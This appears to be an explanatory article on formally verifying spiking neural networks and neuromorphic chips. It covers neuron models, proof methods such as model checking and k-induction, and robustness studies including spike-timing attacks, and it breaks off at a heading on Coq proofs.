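# Formal verification of spiking neural networks and neuromorphic hardware, and what component proofs establish about whole systems

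## What is a spiking neural network, and what does it mean to verify one?

A spiking neural network (SNN) is a neural network whose units exchange discrete pulses over time instead of continuous values. These pulses, called spikes, are all alike, so the information lies in which neurons fire and when. Biological neurons signal in roughly this way, and neuroscientists use SNNs to model neural circuits. Engineers value SNNs mainly for their low energy use, because a circuit that works only when a spike arrives can idle the rest of the time. Neuromorphic hardware takes advantage of this by using chips whose circuits implement neurons and synapses directly and respond to spikes.

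Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Engineers have long applied it to processors and critical software, and a small group of researchers now applies it to SNNs and the chips that run them. Most of their proofs cover only one part of a system, which may be a single neuron, a circuit of two or three neurons, a trained network, or a block of a chip. How much such a proof establishes about a whole device depends on exactly what it covers, starting with the equations of the neuron.

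### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A unit in a conventional neural network adds up its weighted inputs, passes the sum through a fixed function and outputs a number. A spiking neuron also carries a value, its membrane potential, from one moment to the next. The name comes from the voltage across the membrane of a living nerve cell, which rests at about −70 millivolts, according to *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*, a December 2025 tutorial by Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down, and if it passes about −55 millivolts, the cell emits a spike and the voltage returns to rest.

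The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron keeps this outline and drops most of the biology. It sums weighted input spikes, loses part of the sum at each step, and fires and resets when the sum reaches a threshold. In the discrete version that verification researchers commonly use, time advances in steps. Let x_i(t) be 1 if a spike arrives on input i at step t and 0 if none does, and let w_i be the weight of that input, positive for an excitatory connection and negative for an inhibitory one. The potential starts at p(0) = 0 and then follows this rule:

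- p(t) = Σ w_i·x_i(t) + r·p(t−1), if the neuron did not fire at step t−1
- p(t) = Σ w_i·x_i(t), if the neuron fired at step t−1

The leak factor r, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old potential that survives a step. The neuron resets after a spike by dropping the second term. It fires at step t, written y(t) = 1, when p(t) is at least the threshold τ; otherwise y(t) = 0. The sequence of ones and zeros is the neuron's spike train. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Coq* (Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues, 2025) uses these equations. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) uses the same rule for the potential but makes firing probabilistic.

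Neuron B has one input, with τ = 1, r = 0.5 and w = 0.6, and it receives a spike at every step.

| Step t | Input x(t) | Carried over | Potential p(t) | Output y(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 (reset) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1 |

Neuron B fires at every third step, giving the spike train 001001... Without the threshold, its potential would climb towards w/(1−r) = 1.2 without reaching it. A neuron with constant input therefore fires only if w/(1−r) > τ, or equivalently w > τ(1−r), which here means 0.6 > 0.5. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, give the same condition for regular firing in their version of the neuron. With a weight of 0.4, the potential would stay below 0.8 and the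 neuron would never fire.

Halving the input stops the output entirely instead of halving it. If a spike reaches neuron B only at every other step, the leak removes too much potential between spikes, so the potential never gets past 0.8 and the neuron never fires.

Details of the model matter for the same reason. *Spiking Neural Networks Hardware Implementations and Challenges* (Bouvier, Valentian and colleagues, 2019) describes a LIF neuron whose leak subtracts a fixed amount from the potential at each step instead of removing a fixed share. With a weight of 0.4, a leak of 0.2 and constant input, this neuron gains 0.2 a step and reaches the threshold at the fifth step. So the claim that a LIF neuron with this weight never fires is true of one common model and false of another. Some models also subtract a constant from the potential at reset instead of clearing it, and many add a refractory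 period, a short time after each spike in which the neuron cannot fire or fires less readily. A proof about one variant has to be checked again before anyone relies on it for another.

A network consists of these neurons and the connections between them. In a feed-forward network, spikes travel only from input to output. In a recurrent network, some connections form loops, so past activity keeps influencing new activity. The weights of a large SNN usually come from training. This is difficult because the standard training algorithm relies on slopes, and the jump from silence to spike has no useful slope. Engineers either train a conventional network and convert it to an SNN, or replace the jump with a smooth curve when computing the weight updates.

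### Spike codes

A spiking network needs a code to represent numbers as spikes. Rate coding, which Bouvier and colleagues describe as the usual choice, represents a value by how many spikes a neuron emits over an observation period. For example, three spikes in ten steps might stand for 0.3. Time-to-first-spike coding represents a value by how soon the neuron fires, with stronger signals producing earlier spikes. Over ten steps, a rate code needs up to ten spikes to distinguish eleven levels, whereas a time-to-first-spike code can distinguish ten levels with a single spike. However, Gebregiorgis and colleagues point out that time-to-first-spike codes are more sensitive to lost spikes, and that most current neuromorphic systems use rate codes. The choice of code determines which outputs count as correct, because two spike trains with the same number of spikes at different times represent the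 same value under a rate code but can represent different values under a timing code.

A small shift in the timing of an input spike can also remove an output spike. Three input spikes in a row make neuron B fire. If the third arrives one step late, B's potential goes 0.6, 0.9, 0.45, 0.825, and B does not fire. *Implementing Spiking Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Architectures* (Huynh, Varshika and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same effect in a neuron with three inputs, where delaying one spike on its way through the hardware removes the output spike.

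### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip consists of many small cores, each of which holds some neurons and stores their input weights nearby. When a neuron fires, its core sends a small packet containing an address, and an on-chip network carries the packet to the cores that hold the receiving neurons.

A digital chip stores the membrane potential as a number in memory. One physical circuit typically updates hundreds of neurons in turn, using the same arithmetic each time. Intel's Loihi and the SpiNNaker 2 system are both digital. Loihi 2, which Intel presented in 2021, has up to a million neurons per chip and can attach an integer to a spike, according to the Russian-language kv.by report *Intel представила второе поколение нейроморфных чипов Loihi II*. The equations above don't cover such spikes, because in them x_i(t) is only ever 0 or 1.

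In a mixed-signal chip, such as BrainScaleS-2 or DYNAPs, analog circuits act as the neurons. A voltage or current behaves like the membrane potential, and only the spikes between neurons travel as digital signals. This design can use very little energy, but it makes the neurons sensitive to noise, temperature and small manufacturing differences between transistors. If such a difference makes neuron B's weight ten per cent too small, 0.54 instead of 0.6, its potential runs 0.54, 0.81, 0.945, 1.0125, and it fires at every fourth step instead of every third.

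Companies now sell both neuromorphic chips and devices that contain them. BrainChip describes its AKD1500 processor as fully digital and lists defence, industrial monitoring and autonomous systems as uses. Innatera, a Dutch company, makes a microcontroller called Pulsar. Innatera says in *Redefining the Cutting Edge* (2025) that partners have built Pulsar into hardware that monitors motors for faults and into smoke detectors that also sense whether people are present. Cox (2026) reports in *Innatera’s Pulsar Delivers Brain-Inspired Computing to Power-Constrained Edge AI Devices* that the chip combines a spiking section with an accelerator for conventional neural networks and an ordinary processor. Even a perfect proof about the spiking network would not cover the accelerator or the processor.

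### Model, specification, proof

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of a system has a precisely defined property, called the specification, in every case the specification covers.

Neuron B is small enough to show all three. The model is the pair of equations with τ = 1, r = 0.5 and w = 0.6. The specification is that after a spike, neuron B stays silent for at least two steps, whatever input arrives. For the proof, suppose the neuron fires at step t. The reset clears the potential, so p(t+1) is at most 0.6, and p(t+2) is at most 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Both values are below 1, so the neuron cannot fire at either step.

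This short proof covers every input train of every length. Simulation could not, because a single input over a hundred steps already allows 2^100 different trains, about 10^30. But the proof applies only to this model. With w = 0.7, the potential two steps after a spike can reach 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05, so the property is false.

The specification just proved is a safety property, which states that something never happens. A finite piece of behaviour is enough to show that a safety property fails, in this case two spikes too close together. A liveness property states that something eventually happens, for example that neuron B eventually fires if an input spike arrives at every step. No finite observation can refute a liveness property, because the event might still come. A liveness property alone therefore gives the user of a machine little assurance, since an alarm that sounds a year late still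 satisfies "the alarm eventually sounds". Adding a deadline, such as "within three steps", makes the property much more useful and turns it into a safety property.

Researchers write such properties in temporal logic, a notation with operators for time. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, and F φ means that φ holds at some step, now or later. So G(y = 0) means that a neuron stays silent permanently, and F(y = 1) means that it spikes at least once. Yao and colleagues combine the operators as FG to express that one of two competing neurons eventually falls silent and stays silent, and use G to express that the refractory period immediately follows every spike.

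Neuron B's liveness property depends on constant input. If a spike arrives only at every other step, the neuron never fires. Most useful statements about a component are conditional in this way. Assume-guarantee contracts make the condition explicit by pairing what a component requires with what it guarantees when those requirements are met.

Verification methods themselves have two properties worth keeping apart. A method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model. It is complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. Running a thousand random simulations and declaring the property proved when none of them violates it would be unsound, since the thousand-and-first might. Sound methods are often incomplete, because they save effort by discarding detail. Imagine a method that records about a silent neuron only that its potential is below 1. Applied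 to neuron B two steps after a spike, it computes an upper limit of 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1, cannot exclude a second spike, and returns "unknown", although the property is true. Such an answer is a nuisance, whereas an unsound "proved" could be dangerous. (The words have narrower uses too. In the theorem of Zandian Jazi and colleagues on rounding weights, "completeness" and "soundness" refer to whether the rounded neuron fires, or stays silent, when the original clearly does.)

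### Three families of proof method

**Model checking** automatically examines every reachable state of a model. If the property fails, the model checker can usually supply a run that leads to the failure, which helps the designer find the cause. The method works most directly on a finite number of states, but neuron B has infinitely many, because its potential can keep halving after a single input spike (0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and so on). Yao and colleagues solve this by rounding the potential down to a whole number and confining it to a fixed range, in their example −500 to 500. That leaves 1,001 values for one neuron, about a million combinations for two, and about a trillion for four, not counting anything else the model has to store. This growth is called state-space explosion, and it is the main reason model checkers have mostly handled very small spiking circuits.

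**SMT solving** searches for a counterexample to the property. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The user writes out the neuron equations for a fixed number of steps, leaves the input spikes as unknowns, and adds the constraint that the property fails. Any solution gives an input that breaks the property; if there is no solution, the property holds for that number of steps. For example, to check that neuron B cannot fire at step 2, the solver looks for x(1) and x(2), each 0 or 1, such that 0.3·x(1) + 0.6·x(2) ≥ 1. The left side is at most 0.9, so there is no solution and B cannot fire at that step. The threshold makes larger problems difficult because each neuron may or may not fire at each step, which gives up to 2^(N·T) firing patterns for N neurons over T steps. Solvers rule out most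 patterns in bulk, but the network's size and the number of steps still limit what they can decide.

In **theorem proving**, a person builds a proof in a program such as Coq (now called Rocq), which checks each step. Bahrami and colleagues argue that model checkers establish properties of neurons only for given ranges of parameters, whereas a proof in Coq can hold for any weights, any threshold and input of any length. Such proofs commonly use induction, which means showing that a property holds at the start and that each step preserves it. The condition w > τ(1−r) is a natural candidate for this treatment, since it concerns all LIF neurons with constant input. Theorem proving takes labour and skill, and when an attempt fails, one can't tell from the failure whether the property is false or the proof is just hard to find.

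### The layers at which a proof can be made

The lowest layer of verification covers a single neuron. A specification might require a minimum gap between spikes, or regular firing under steady input. The next layer covers small circuits, including archetypes, which consist of a few neurons and have one characteristic behaviour. For example, two neurons that inhibit each other form an archetype, and a typical specification is that one ends up silent while the other keeps firing.

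A trained network may contain thousands of neurons, and nobody can write down what each one should do, because training set the weights. Specifications therefore concern the network's output, for example that a slight change to an image never alters the label the network assigns to it.

At the chip layer, verification means checking whether the hardware carries out the equations, given its own rounding, timing and way of delivering spikes. The top layer is the whole machine, meaning the network, chip, sensors, motors and physical surroundings together. *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (2024) belongs to this layer. A cyber-physical system is one in which computation steers a physical process.

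The specification uses different terms at each layer, from spikes to labels to doses or distances. Suppose that neuron B triggers an infusion pump and that one step lasts a second. Its two silent steps after each spike guarantee at least three seconds between doses only if each spike releases a single dose, the chip keeps to the assumed step length and weight, and nothing else can start the pump. None of these conditions appears in neuron B's equations, so each needs its own proof or test.

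## Why is formal proof proposed for spiking systems when they can be tested?

Engineers test spiking networks by running them on recorded inputs and counting the wrong answers, which may be enough for many products. Proponents of formal proof are concerned with uses in which a single wrong answer can injure someone. They also argue that passing a test is weak evidence about a spiking network because it computes with spike times.

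### Safety-critical uses, actual and proposed

In *Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems*, Pradhan, King and colleagues (2023) write that designers increasingly use SNNs in safety-critical fields such as implantable medical devices, autonomous vehicles and space robotics. They verify models of two systems, a PID controller (a standard feedback loop for holding a quantity at its target) and a controller that makes one car follow another.

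The products on sale have more modest uses. Innatera's chip is in smoke detectors, which are safety devices of a kind, but failing to notice that someone is in the room is much less serious than an implant failing. BrainChip lists autonomous systems among its intended markets, but that doesn't show that any such machine is running. The case for proof therefore mostly concerns machines that people want to build, and the proposals aren't evidence that spiking networks already steer cars. Starting early still makes sense, because proof methods take years to mature.

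### How much of the input space can tests cover?

A network with 10 input lines that runs for 20 time steps has 2^200 possible inputs, about 1.6 × 10^60, because each line either carries a spike or doesn't at each step. A tester who had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in 10^33 of them. The number is so large because the network reads its lines at every time step. If it read them only once, it would have 1,024 possible inputs.

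A conventional network with ten inputs of 256 levels each also has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, about 10^24. Most of the 2^200 spike patterns would never occur in practice, and the spike code can rule out many more. If every line fires exactly once, as in a time-to-first-spike code, only 20^10 patterns remain, or about 10^13.

A tester might instead check only inputs close to a recorded one. If a disturbance can add or remove a spike at any of the 200 positions, there are 200 ways to make one change but about 2.6 billion ways to make up to five. Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, compare such counts for different codes. They conclude that with eight or more time steps, the set of disturbed inputs is exponentially smaller if each input neuron fires once and a disturbance can only shift that spike.

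Random testing can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If n randomly chosen tests all pass, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 passes, that limit is about one in a thousand, so a device that makes one decision a second could still fail about 86 times a day. The limit applies only if the test inputs resemble those in actual use, and a damaged sensor or an attacker can produce inputs unlike those tested.

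### Why one test says little about its neighbours

Testing a conventional network on one input can sometimes bound its output for all nearby inputs. This works if testers know the maximum change in output for a given change in input. A spiking neuron has no such maximum at its threshold, where an arbitrarily small difference in potential determines whether it spikes.

Neuron B (weight 0.6, leak factor 0.5, threshold 1) shows how long the effect can last. If its input spikes arrive at steps 1, 2 and 3, and then at every step from 5 onwards, it fires at steps 3, 7, 10, 13 and so on. If the third input spike arrives one step late, at step 4, the neuron does not fire at step 3. It keeps part of its potential and fires at steps 5, 8, 11, 14 and so on. The two output trains never spike at the same step, although the inputs differ only in the timing of one spike and the neuron loses half its stored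 potential at every step. This happens because the reset restarts the build-up at a different step, and the regular input preserves the difference.

The difference hardly matters under a rate code, since both trains settle at one spike every three steps. But if B inhibits another neuron, a missing spike in B's train can let that neuron fire, and an extra spike can stop it from firing.

Most small disturbances have no such effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that the neurons most at risk are those with potentials near the firing threshold. If normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ disturbs a potential V, the neuron's output flips at that step with probability Φ(−|V − τ|/σ), where τ is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 1 and σ = 0.05, a neuron at 0.98 flips about 34 per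 cent of the time, and one at 0.8 about three times in 100,000. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a training method that pushes potentials away from the threshold. A test that records only the network's final answer does not show how many neurons were close to flipping.

### A speech classifier with hidden weak spots

Experiments are needed to find how often these flips affect the final answer. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) measures this for a network that recognises 35 spoken commands. A model of the inner ear turns each recording into spikes, which the network receives as counts for 140 channels in 5-millisecond time bins. The network has 3.3 million trainable parameters and labels 86 per cent of 9,981 validation recordings correctly.

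Dikmen took 100 of these recordings and changed each one as little as the input format allows, by moving one unit of spike count to the previous or next bin in the same channel. Dikmen then ran the network on all 725,070 possible variants.

| Effect of the move on the network's answer | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unchanged | 699,250 | 96.44% |
| Correct answer becomes wrong | 5,157 | 0.71% |
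| Wrong answer becomes correct | 9,031 | 1.25% |
| Wrong answer becomes a different wrong one | 11,632 | 1.60% |

Average accuracy can hide failures on individual recordings. The network labels 84 of the 100 undisturbed recordings correctly, and if each recording gets one random move, expected accuracy rises slightly, from 84.00 to 84.54 per cent, because corrections outweigh new errors. But 13 of the 84 correctly labelled recordings have at least one variant that the network mislabels. Five of these recordings account for 93 per cent of the harmful variants, while another has only one among its 6,941 variants.

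A tester who tried 100 random variants of each of the 84 recordings could expect to find only 7.6 of the 13 vulnerable ones. Dikmen also used another 8,400 runs to test the variants that were most dangerous according to the network's gradients, and found seven or eight. With ten times as many runs, each approach still missed about two or three.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to how many variants changed the answer when Dikmen repeated the exercise on two smaller spiking networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks were 72.3 and 72.5 per cent accurate, but the second had 5.2 times as many such variants, with the difference concentrated in four recordings.

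Even without disturbances, 531 of the 9,981 answers changed when Dikmen reversed the order of the recordings within each batch. The program had mixed different recordings along the time axis of some neurons, so potential built up during one recording could affect the next. Keeping the recordings separate in those neurons removed the effect.

The main results come from one trained network and 100 recordings. Dikmen tested no conventional network for comparison, so the study can't show that spiking caused these results. Dikmen also warns that moving one count to the next bin does not model real sensor noise.

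For the other 71 correct recordings, the exercise amounts to a brute-force proof that no single move of this kind makes the network wrong, at least as Dikmen ran it. That was feasible because a recording has only about 7,250 variants on average. Two moves would produce roughly 26 million variants per recording, and three would produce more than 60 billion. Formal methods become attractive at that scale because they can rule out large groups of variants without running each one.

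### Attacks that only move spikes

*Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who knows the network's parameters and can shift many existing spikes in time at once, but can't add, delete or resize any. A budget limits how far each spike moves, how far all of them move in total, or how many move. Every input line keeps its spike count, so a check on firing rates would not reveal the attack.

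The recordings come from event cameras, whose pixels emit a spike when the brightness changes, and show handwritten digits, hand gestures and pictures of objects. Yu and colleagues divided each recording into ten time bins, trained three types of network on each data set, and attacked only samples the network classified correctly. When the input recorded only whether a spike occurred in a bin, shifting spikes by at most one bin changed the answer for 92 to 100 per cent of samples, depending on the network. On the gesture data, moving 4,000 spikes, about 2.5 per cent of the total, changed the answer for more than 98 per cent of samples.

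Networks that received the number of spikes in each bin usually held up better. For one gesture network, the attack's success rate at a total shift of 8,000 bins was about 65 per cent with counts and 99.6 per cent without them. Training on shifted examples helped only partly. The best gesture network trained this way classified 72 per cent of undisturbed samples correctly, compared with about 95 per cent after normal training. Its accuracy fell to 51 per cent when the attacker could move 4,000 spikes.

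Yu and colleagues call the threat realistic because event cameras have timing noise. This argument is more convincing for small shifts than for large ones, since with ten bins, one bin is a tenth of the recording. Natural noise also isn't chosen to cause the most damage. The percentages describe a worst case and don't measure how often a network would fail in ordinary use.

The study also shows why a failed attack is poor evidence of safety. When Yu and colleagues removed one part of their search method, its success rate against a gesture network fell from 98.5 to 76.6 per cent. A tester with only the weaker version would have concluded that 23 per cent of the samples were safe, when nearly all of them had a damaging shift. Only a proof or an exhaustive search can show that no such weakness exists. Certified robustness methods try to provide such proofs for trained networks.

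### Reasons for caution

Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* that SNNs are inherently robust to noise, because the shape of a spike carries no information and each neuron emits a new one, so distortion doesn't build up from layer to layer. They also trained a conventional network and an equivalent spiking one on each of three image sets, then attacked both with standard methods that compute harmful changes to pixel values. Accuracy fell in both as the attacks grew stronger, but the spiking networks stayed more accurate, and the gap was especially clear on the most difficult set.

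The argument about fresh spikes holds for distorted pulses but not for late ones, because a late pulse may make the next neuron fire late or not at all. The experiments concern pixel values, so they don't address the timing attacks of Yu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues hold the opposite view, that SNNs remain as vulnerable to attack as conventional networks.

Tests with these attacks may also overstate robustness. The attacks need gradients, so the attacker has to replace the neuron's jump with a smooth curve, as engineers do when training the network. Dikmen cites Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who found that the choice of curve can materially change how robust an SNN appears. Part of the advantage that Spyrou and colleagues measured could therefore reflect weaker attacks. Their results support the modest claim that some spiking networks lose accuracy more slowly under some attacks, which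 is no substitute for verification where a single failure matters.

A more practical objection is that proof is harder to get for spiking networks than for conventional ones. Seong and colleagues, who work on SNN verification, describe the field as at an early stage. They expect verification to be generally harder for SNNs because these networks add a time dimension and a neuron's output is a step function. In one of their experiments, they tested rate-coded networks with 20 hidden neurons and five time steps against a single changed spike. The solver failed to reach a decision for 13 of 14 clothing images within 150,000 seconds (almost 42 hours) each. Networks with a time-to-first-spike code were much easier to verify. In 2026, Zandian Jazi and colleagues still named state-space explosion as the shared limitation of earlier SNN verification work. A designer who needs a proof and can accept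 the higher power use might therefore do better with a conventional network.

Some products may not need a proof. Spyrou and colleagues describe tests that check a chip after manufacture and during use, along with monitors built into the chip. One monitor counts the spikes a neuron emits after its last input spike and raises an alarm if there are too many. There is a good case that testing and monitoring are enough for low-risk uses, though Spyrou and colleagues don't make it. For example, if a spiking sensor misses one motor fault in a hundred and a technician inspects the motor every week anyway, the average error rate is the figure that matters, and ordinary tests measure it well. A formal check that stops at the first counterexample would show that an error is possible, but not how common it is.

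The case is much weaker for an infusion pump that runs unattended. The spike-counting monitor detects a neuron that fires without cause, but it would raise no alarm if every neuron worked correctly and the network still chose the wrong dose.

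## What can be proved about one neuron or a small circuit?

The most general proofs about spiking systems cover single neurons and circuits of two or three neurons. Most of this work deals with deterministic neurons, which always give the same output for the same input, and much of it comes from a biologically motivated group based at Université Côte d'Azur and the University of Ottawa. *On the use of formal methods to model and verify neuronal archetypes* (De Maria, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) starts from the theory that a small set of circuits, called archetypes, make up larger neural circuits as words make up sentences. Recordings from living tissue rarely show which neurons are physically connected, so the group studies the archetypes as mathematical models. The proofs hold for these models whether or not the theory is right.

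### The seven archetypes

| Archetype | Connections | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple series | Each neuron excites the next | The last neuron repeats or thins out the input, some steps late |
| Series with multiple outputs | The same chain, with every neuron's output observed | Spikes travel along the chain |
| Parallel composition | One neuron excites several others | Several neurons respond to the same signal |
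| Positive loop | Two neurons excite each other | A brief signal lasts longer, possibly for ever |
| Negative loop | An activator excites an inhibitor, which inhibits the activator | Both neurons oscillate |
| Inhibition | One neuron inhibits another | The inhibited neuron eventually falls silent |
| Contralateral inhibition | Two or more neurons inhibit each other | One keeps firing and the others fall silent ("winner takes all") |

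Bahrami and colleagues mention two well-known biological examples of contralateral inhibition: the circuits behind walking and other rhythmic movements, and neurons in the amygdala that select between active and passive responses to fear.

### Delayers and filters

A neuron with a single input can behave in only two ways. If the input weight is at least the threshold, one spike is enough to make the neuron fire, so it repeats its input one step late, and the group calls it a delayer. (By convention in these models, an output appears one step after the input that caused it.) If the weight is below the threshold, the neuron needs several spikes to fire and can never fire at two consecutive steps, and the group calls it a filter. Neuron B is a filter that passes one spike in three under constant input.

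A filter's output depends on what comes before it. De Maria and colleagues (2022) remark that a filter passing one spike in two, followed by a filter passing one in three, passes one in six, while the opposite order gives silence. The first result doesn't hold for all parameters. Neuron B never fires when its input arrives at every other step, so putting a one-in-two filter in front of it gives silence, not one spike in six. A label such as "one-in-three filter" describes a neuron's response to constant input and doesn't determine its response to other inputs.

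### Lustre programs and observers

Lustre is a programming language for systems that react to inputs step by step. Each variable is a stream with one value per step, and a program is a set of equations between streams. *Verification of Temporal Properties of Neuronal Archetypes Using Synchronous Models* (de Maria, Muzy and colleagues, 2016) uses Lustre to describe the archetypes, and the 2022 article extends that work.

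Their neuron uses its inputs from the current step and the four before it. It multiplies them by the input weight and by the coefficients 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, newest first, and compares the total with a threshold of 105. The model uses whole numbers to speed up the checks. With a weight of 11, one spike contributes 110, which exceeds the threshold, so the neuron is a delayer. With a weight of 10, one spike contributes 100, which is too little, but two in a row give 100 + 50, so the neuron is a filter.

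The coefficients look like those of a leak factor of 0.5 (10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625), rounded up, and the rounding can change whether the neuron fires. With a weight of 5 and constant input, the exact potential climbs towards 100 and never reaches the threshold, but the program's total reaches 5 × 21 = 105 at the fifth spike, and the neuron fires. A proof that this neuron eventually fires would therefore hold for the Lustre program but not for the LIF equations.

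The user states a property by writing an observer, a second program that runs alongside the circuit, reads its inputs and outputs, and returns "true" at every step where the property still holds. The model checker then has to prove that the observer always returns "true".

The negative loop is a good example. Suppose that both neurons are delayers when the inhibiting connection is ignored, that the inhibition is suitably strong, and that the activator receives a spike at every step.

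| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inhibitor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The activator fires at steps 2 and 3 because nothing inhibits it yet. The inhibitor repeats those spikes one step late, at steps 3 and 4, which silences the activator at steps 4 and 5. The inhibitor then stops firing and the cycle starts again, so the activator's output repeats the pattern 1100 from step 2 onwards.

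In this pattern, each value is the opposite of the value two steps earlier. Any stream with that feature must repeat 1100, though it may start partway through the pattern. The observer therefore needs to remember only two values. With the variables renamed, it reads:

```
one_ago = true -> pre(out)
two_ago = true -> pre(one_ago)
ok      = if out then not two_ago else two_ago
```

Here `pre` gives a stream's previous value, and the value before the arrow applies at the first step. At step 2 the activator fires, but `two_ago` still has its starting value "true", so the observer as printed reports a violation. The single-neuron observer in the 2022 article exempts the first two steps, and the oscillation observer needs the same exemption when applied to the activator. An observer can contain mistakes, so anyone relying on the proof has to check it as well as the circuit.

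### How Kind2 reaches a proof

Kind2, the model checker that the group prefers, uses an SMT solver and a technique called k-induction. It makes two checks for some number k:

1. Starting from the initial state, no violation occurs in the first k steps.
2. Starting from any state whatever, k steps without a violation are never followed by a violation.

If both checks succeed, the property holds at every step of every run, however long.

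A simplified negative loop shows why k matters. Under constant input and with suitable weights, the loop follows two rules: the activator fires unless the inhibitor fired one step earlier, and the inhibitor fires if the activator fired one step earlier. With k = 1, the second check fails. It allows a starting state in which the observer's memory shows that the activator has just fired, although the inhibitor is silent. No real run contains such a state, but the check does not exclude it. With k = 2, the value that the observer uses must come from an actual output of the activator. The activator's output at step t is then the opposite of the inhibitor's at step t−1, which equals the activator's at step t−2. A violation is impossible, and the proof succeeds. (The full program also stores each neuron's recent inputs, which add to the states that the solver must consider.)

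The group used this approach for the properties below. Each holds for the parameters they chose.

| Circuit | Condition on the input | Property |
|---|---|---|
| One-input neuron | Any spike train | It behaves as a delayer or as a filter |
| Series of n neurons | Any spike train | It repeats the input n steps late, or it starts with at least n+1 silent steps and never fires twice in a row |
| Series of n delayers with multiple outputs | The output of a filter that passes one spike in n | Only one neuron fires at a time |
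| Parallel composition | Any spike train | The number of spikes per step stays within given bounds |
| Negative loop of two delayers | A spike at every step | The activator repeats 1100, and the inhibitor does the same one step later |
| Inhibition | A spike at every step to both neurons | The inhibited neuron eventually stays silent |
| Contralateral inhibition | A spike at every step to every neuron | From some step on, one neuron is active and the others are silent |

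"Eventually stays silent" is partly a liveness property, so an observer can't refute it. De Maria and colleagues therefore checked inhibition in 2016 using a safety property, namely that the inhibited neuron's output never switches from silence to firing.

Kind2 took at most 0.15 seconds for a single neuron and 0.25 seconds for an archetype on a modest personal computer. The choice of tool mattered more than the choice of computer. In the 2016 comparison, Kind2 settled all seven properties under test, while the model checker Nbac settled three and the model checker Lesar settled none. A negative answer from these tools may mean only that the tool reached no conclusion, not that the property is false.

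Model checking also exposed faulty circuits. The 2016 report describes a series of four neurons whose last neuron never fires, even under constant input, and a parallel circuit in which one neuron's weight is too low for it ever to fire. The group also found a series of three neurons that behaves exactly like a particular series of four, so a designer could replace the longer series with the shorter one.

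The winner-takes-all property depends heavily on the parameters. When the 2016 team varied the two inhibitory weights, some pairs of weights produced a winner within four steps and others had produced none after ten. Some circuits never produce one. For example, two identical neurons with threshold 1, an external weight of 1 and an inhibitory weight of −1 both fire, silence each other at the next step, and repeat this cycle forever.

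### Timed automata

Lustre divides time into equal steps, whereas a timed automaton measures continuous time with clocks. The automaton is a diagram of states and transitions, and its clocks can limit how long it stays in a state or when it may leave. De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa (2018), in *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata with parameter learning*, represent each neuron as one timed automaton and use the model checker Uppaal to examine networks of them.

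The neuron collects spikes for a fixed accumulation period before it updates its potential. Unlike the Lustre neuron, it has an explicit refractory period that the designer can set. It enters this period after firing and loses any spike that arrives before the period ends.

The input also comes from an automaton, so the condition on the input is part of the model. This automaton can produce a regular spike train, which has an arbitrary beginning followed by a pattern that repeats forever, or it can emit spikes freely. A result obtained with a regular train applies only to that train.

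The team established the highest threshold at which a neuron can still fire. They also showed that nothing before a neuron's last spike affects its later behaviour. They took further properties from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's list of typical responses that a biologically realistic neuron should show. They proved that their neuron can reproduce the responses expected of a LIF neuron and cannot reproduce the others. For each missing response, they described an extension of the model that can produce it.

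They then used the model to find weights. The user specifies the desired output, and the method adjusts the weights until the network produces it. In the version that uses model checking, a failed check returns a counterexample, which shows whether an output neuron fired when it shouldn't have or failed to fire, and so whether its input needs to be weaker or stronger.

Suppose, for example, that the specification requires neuron B to fire at the second step of a constant input. With a weight of 0.6, the counterexample shows a potential of 0.9 at that step, which is too low for B to fire. Raising the weight to 0.7 gives 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05, and the next check succeeds. If B had stayed silent because an earlier neuron sent it no spike, the method could instead correct the earlier neuron's weights.

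The team tried the method on networks of mutually inhibiting neurons. When the version that uses model checking succeeds, it proves that the resulting network has the specified property for the specified input. A second version uses simulation instead, so the network it produces has only passed a test.

Pradhan, King and colleagues, whose 2023 work concerns controllers, also translate spiking networks into timed automata. According to Bahrami and colleagues, the translation is sound, and it covers three neuron models: LIF, quadratic integrate-and-fire (in which the potential's growth depends on its square) and Izhikevich's model (which adds a second variable for recovery after a spike). Pradhan's team verified several biologically plausible behaviours of single neurons for all three. Covering the richer models matters for hardware because a designer whose chip uses one of them can't rely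 on a proof about the LIF neuron.

### Proofs in Coq

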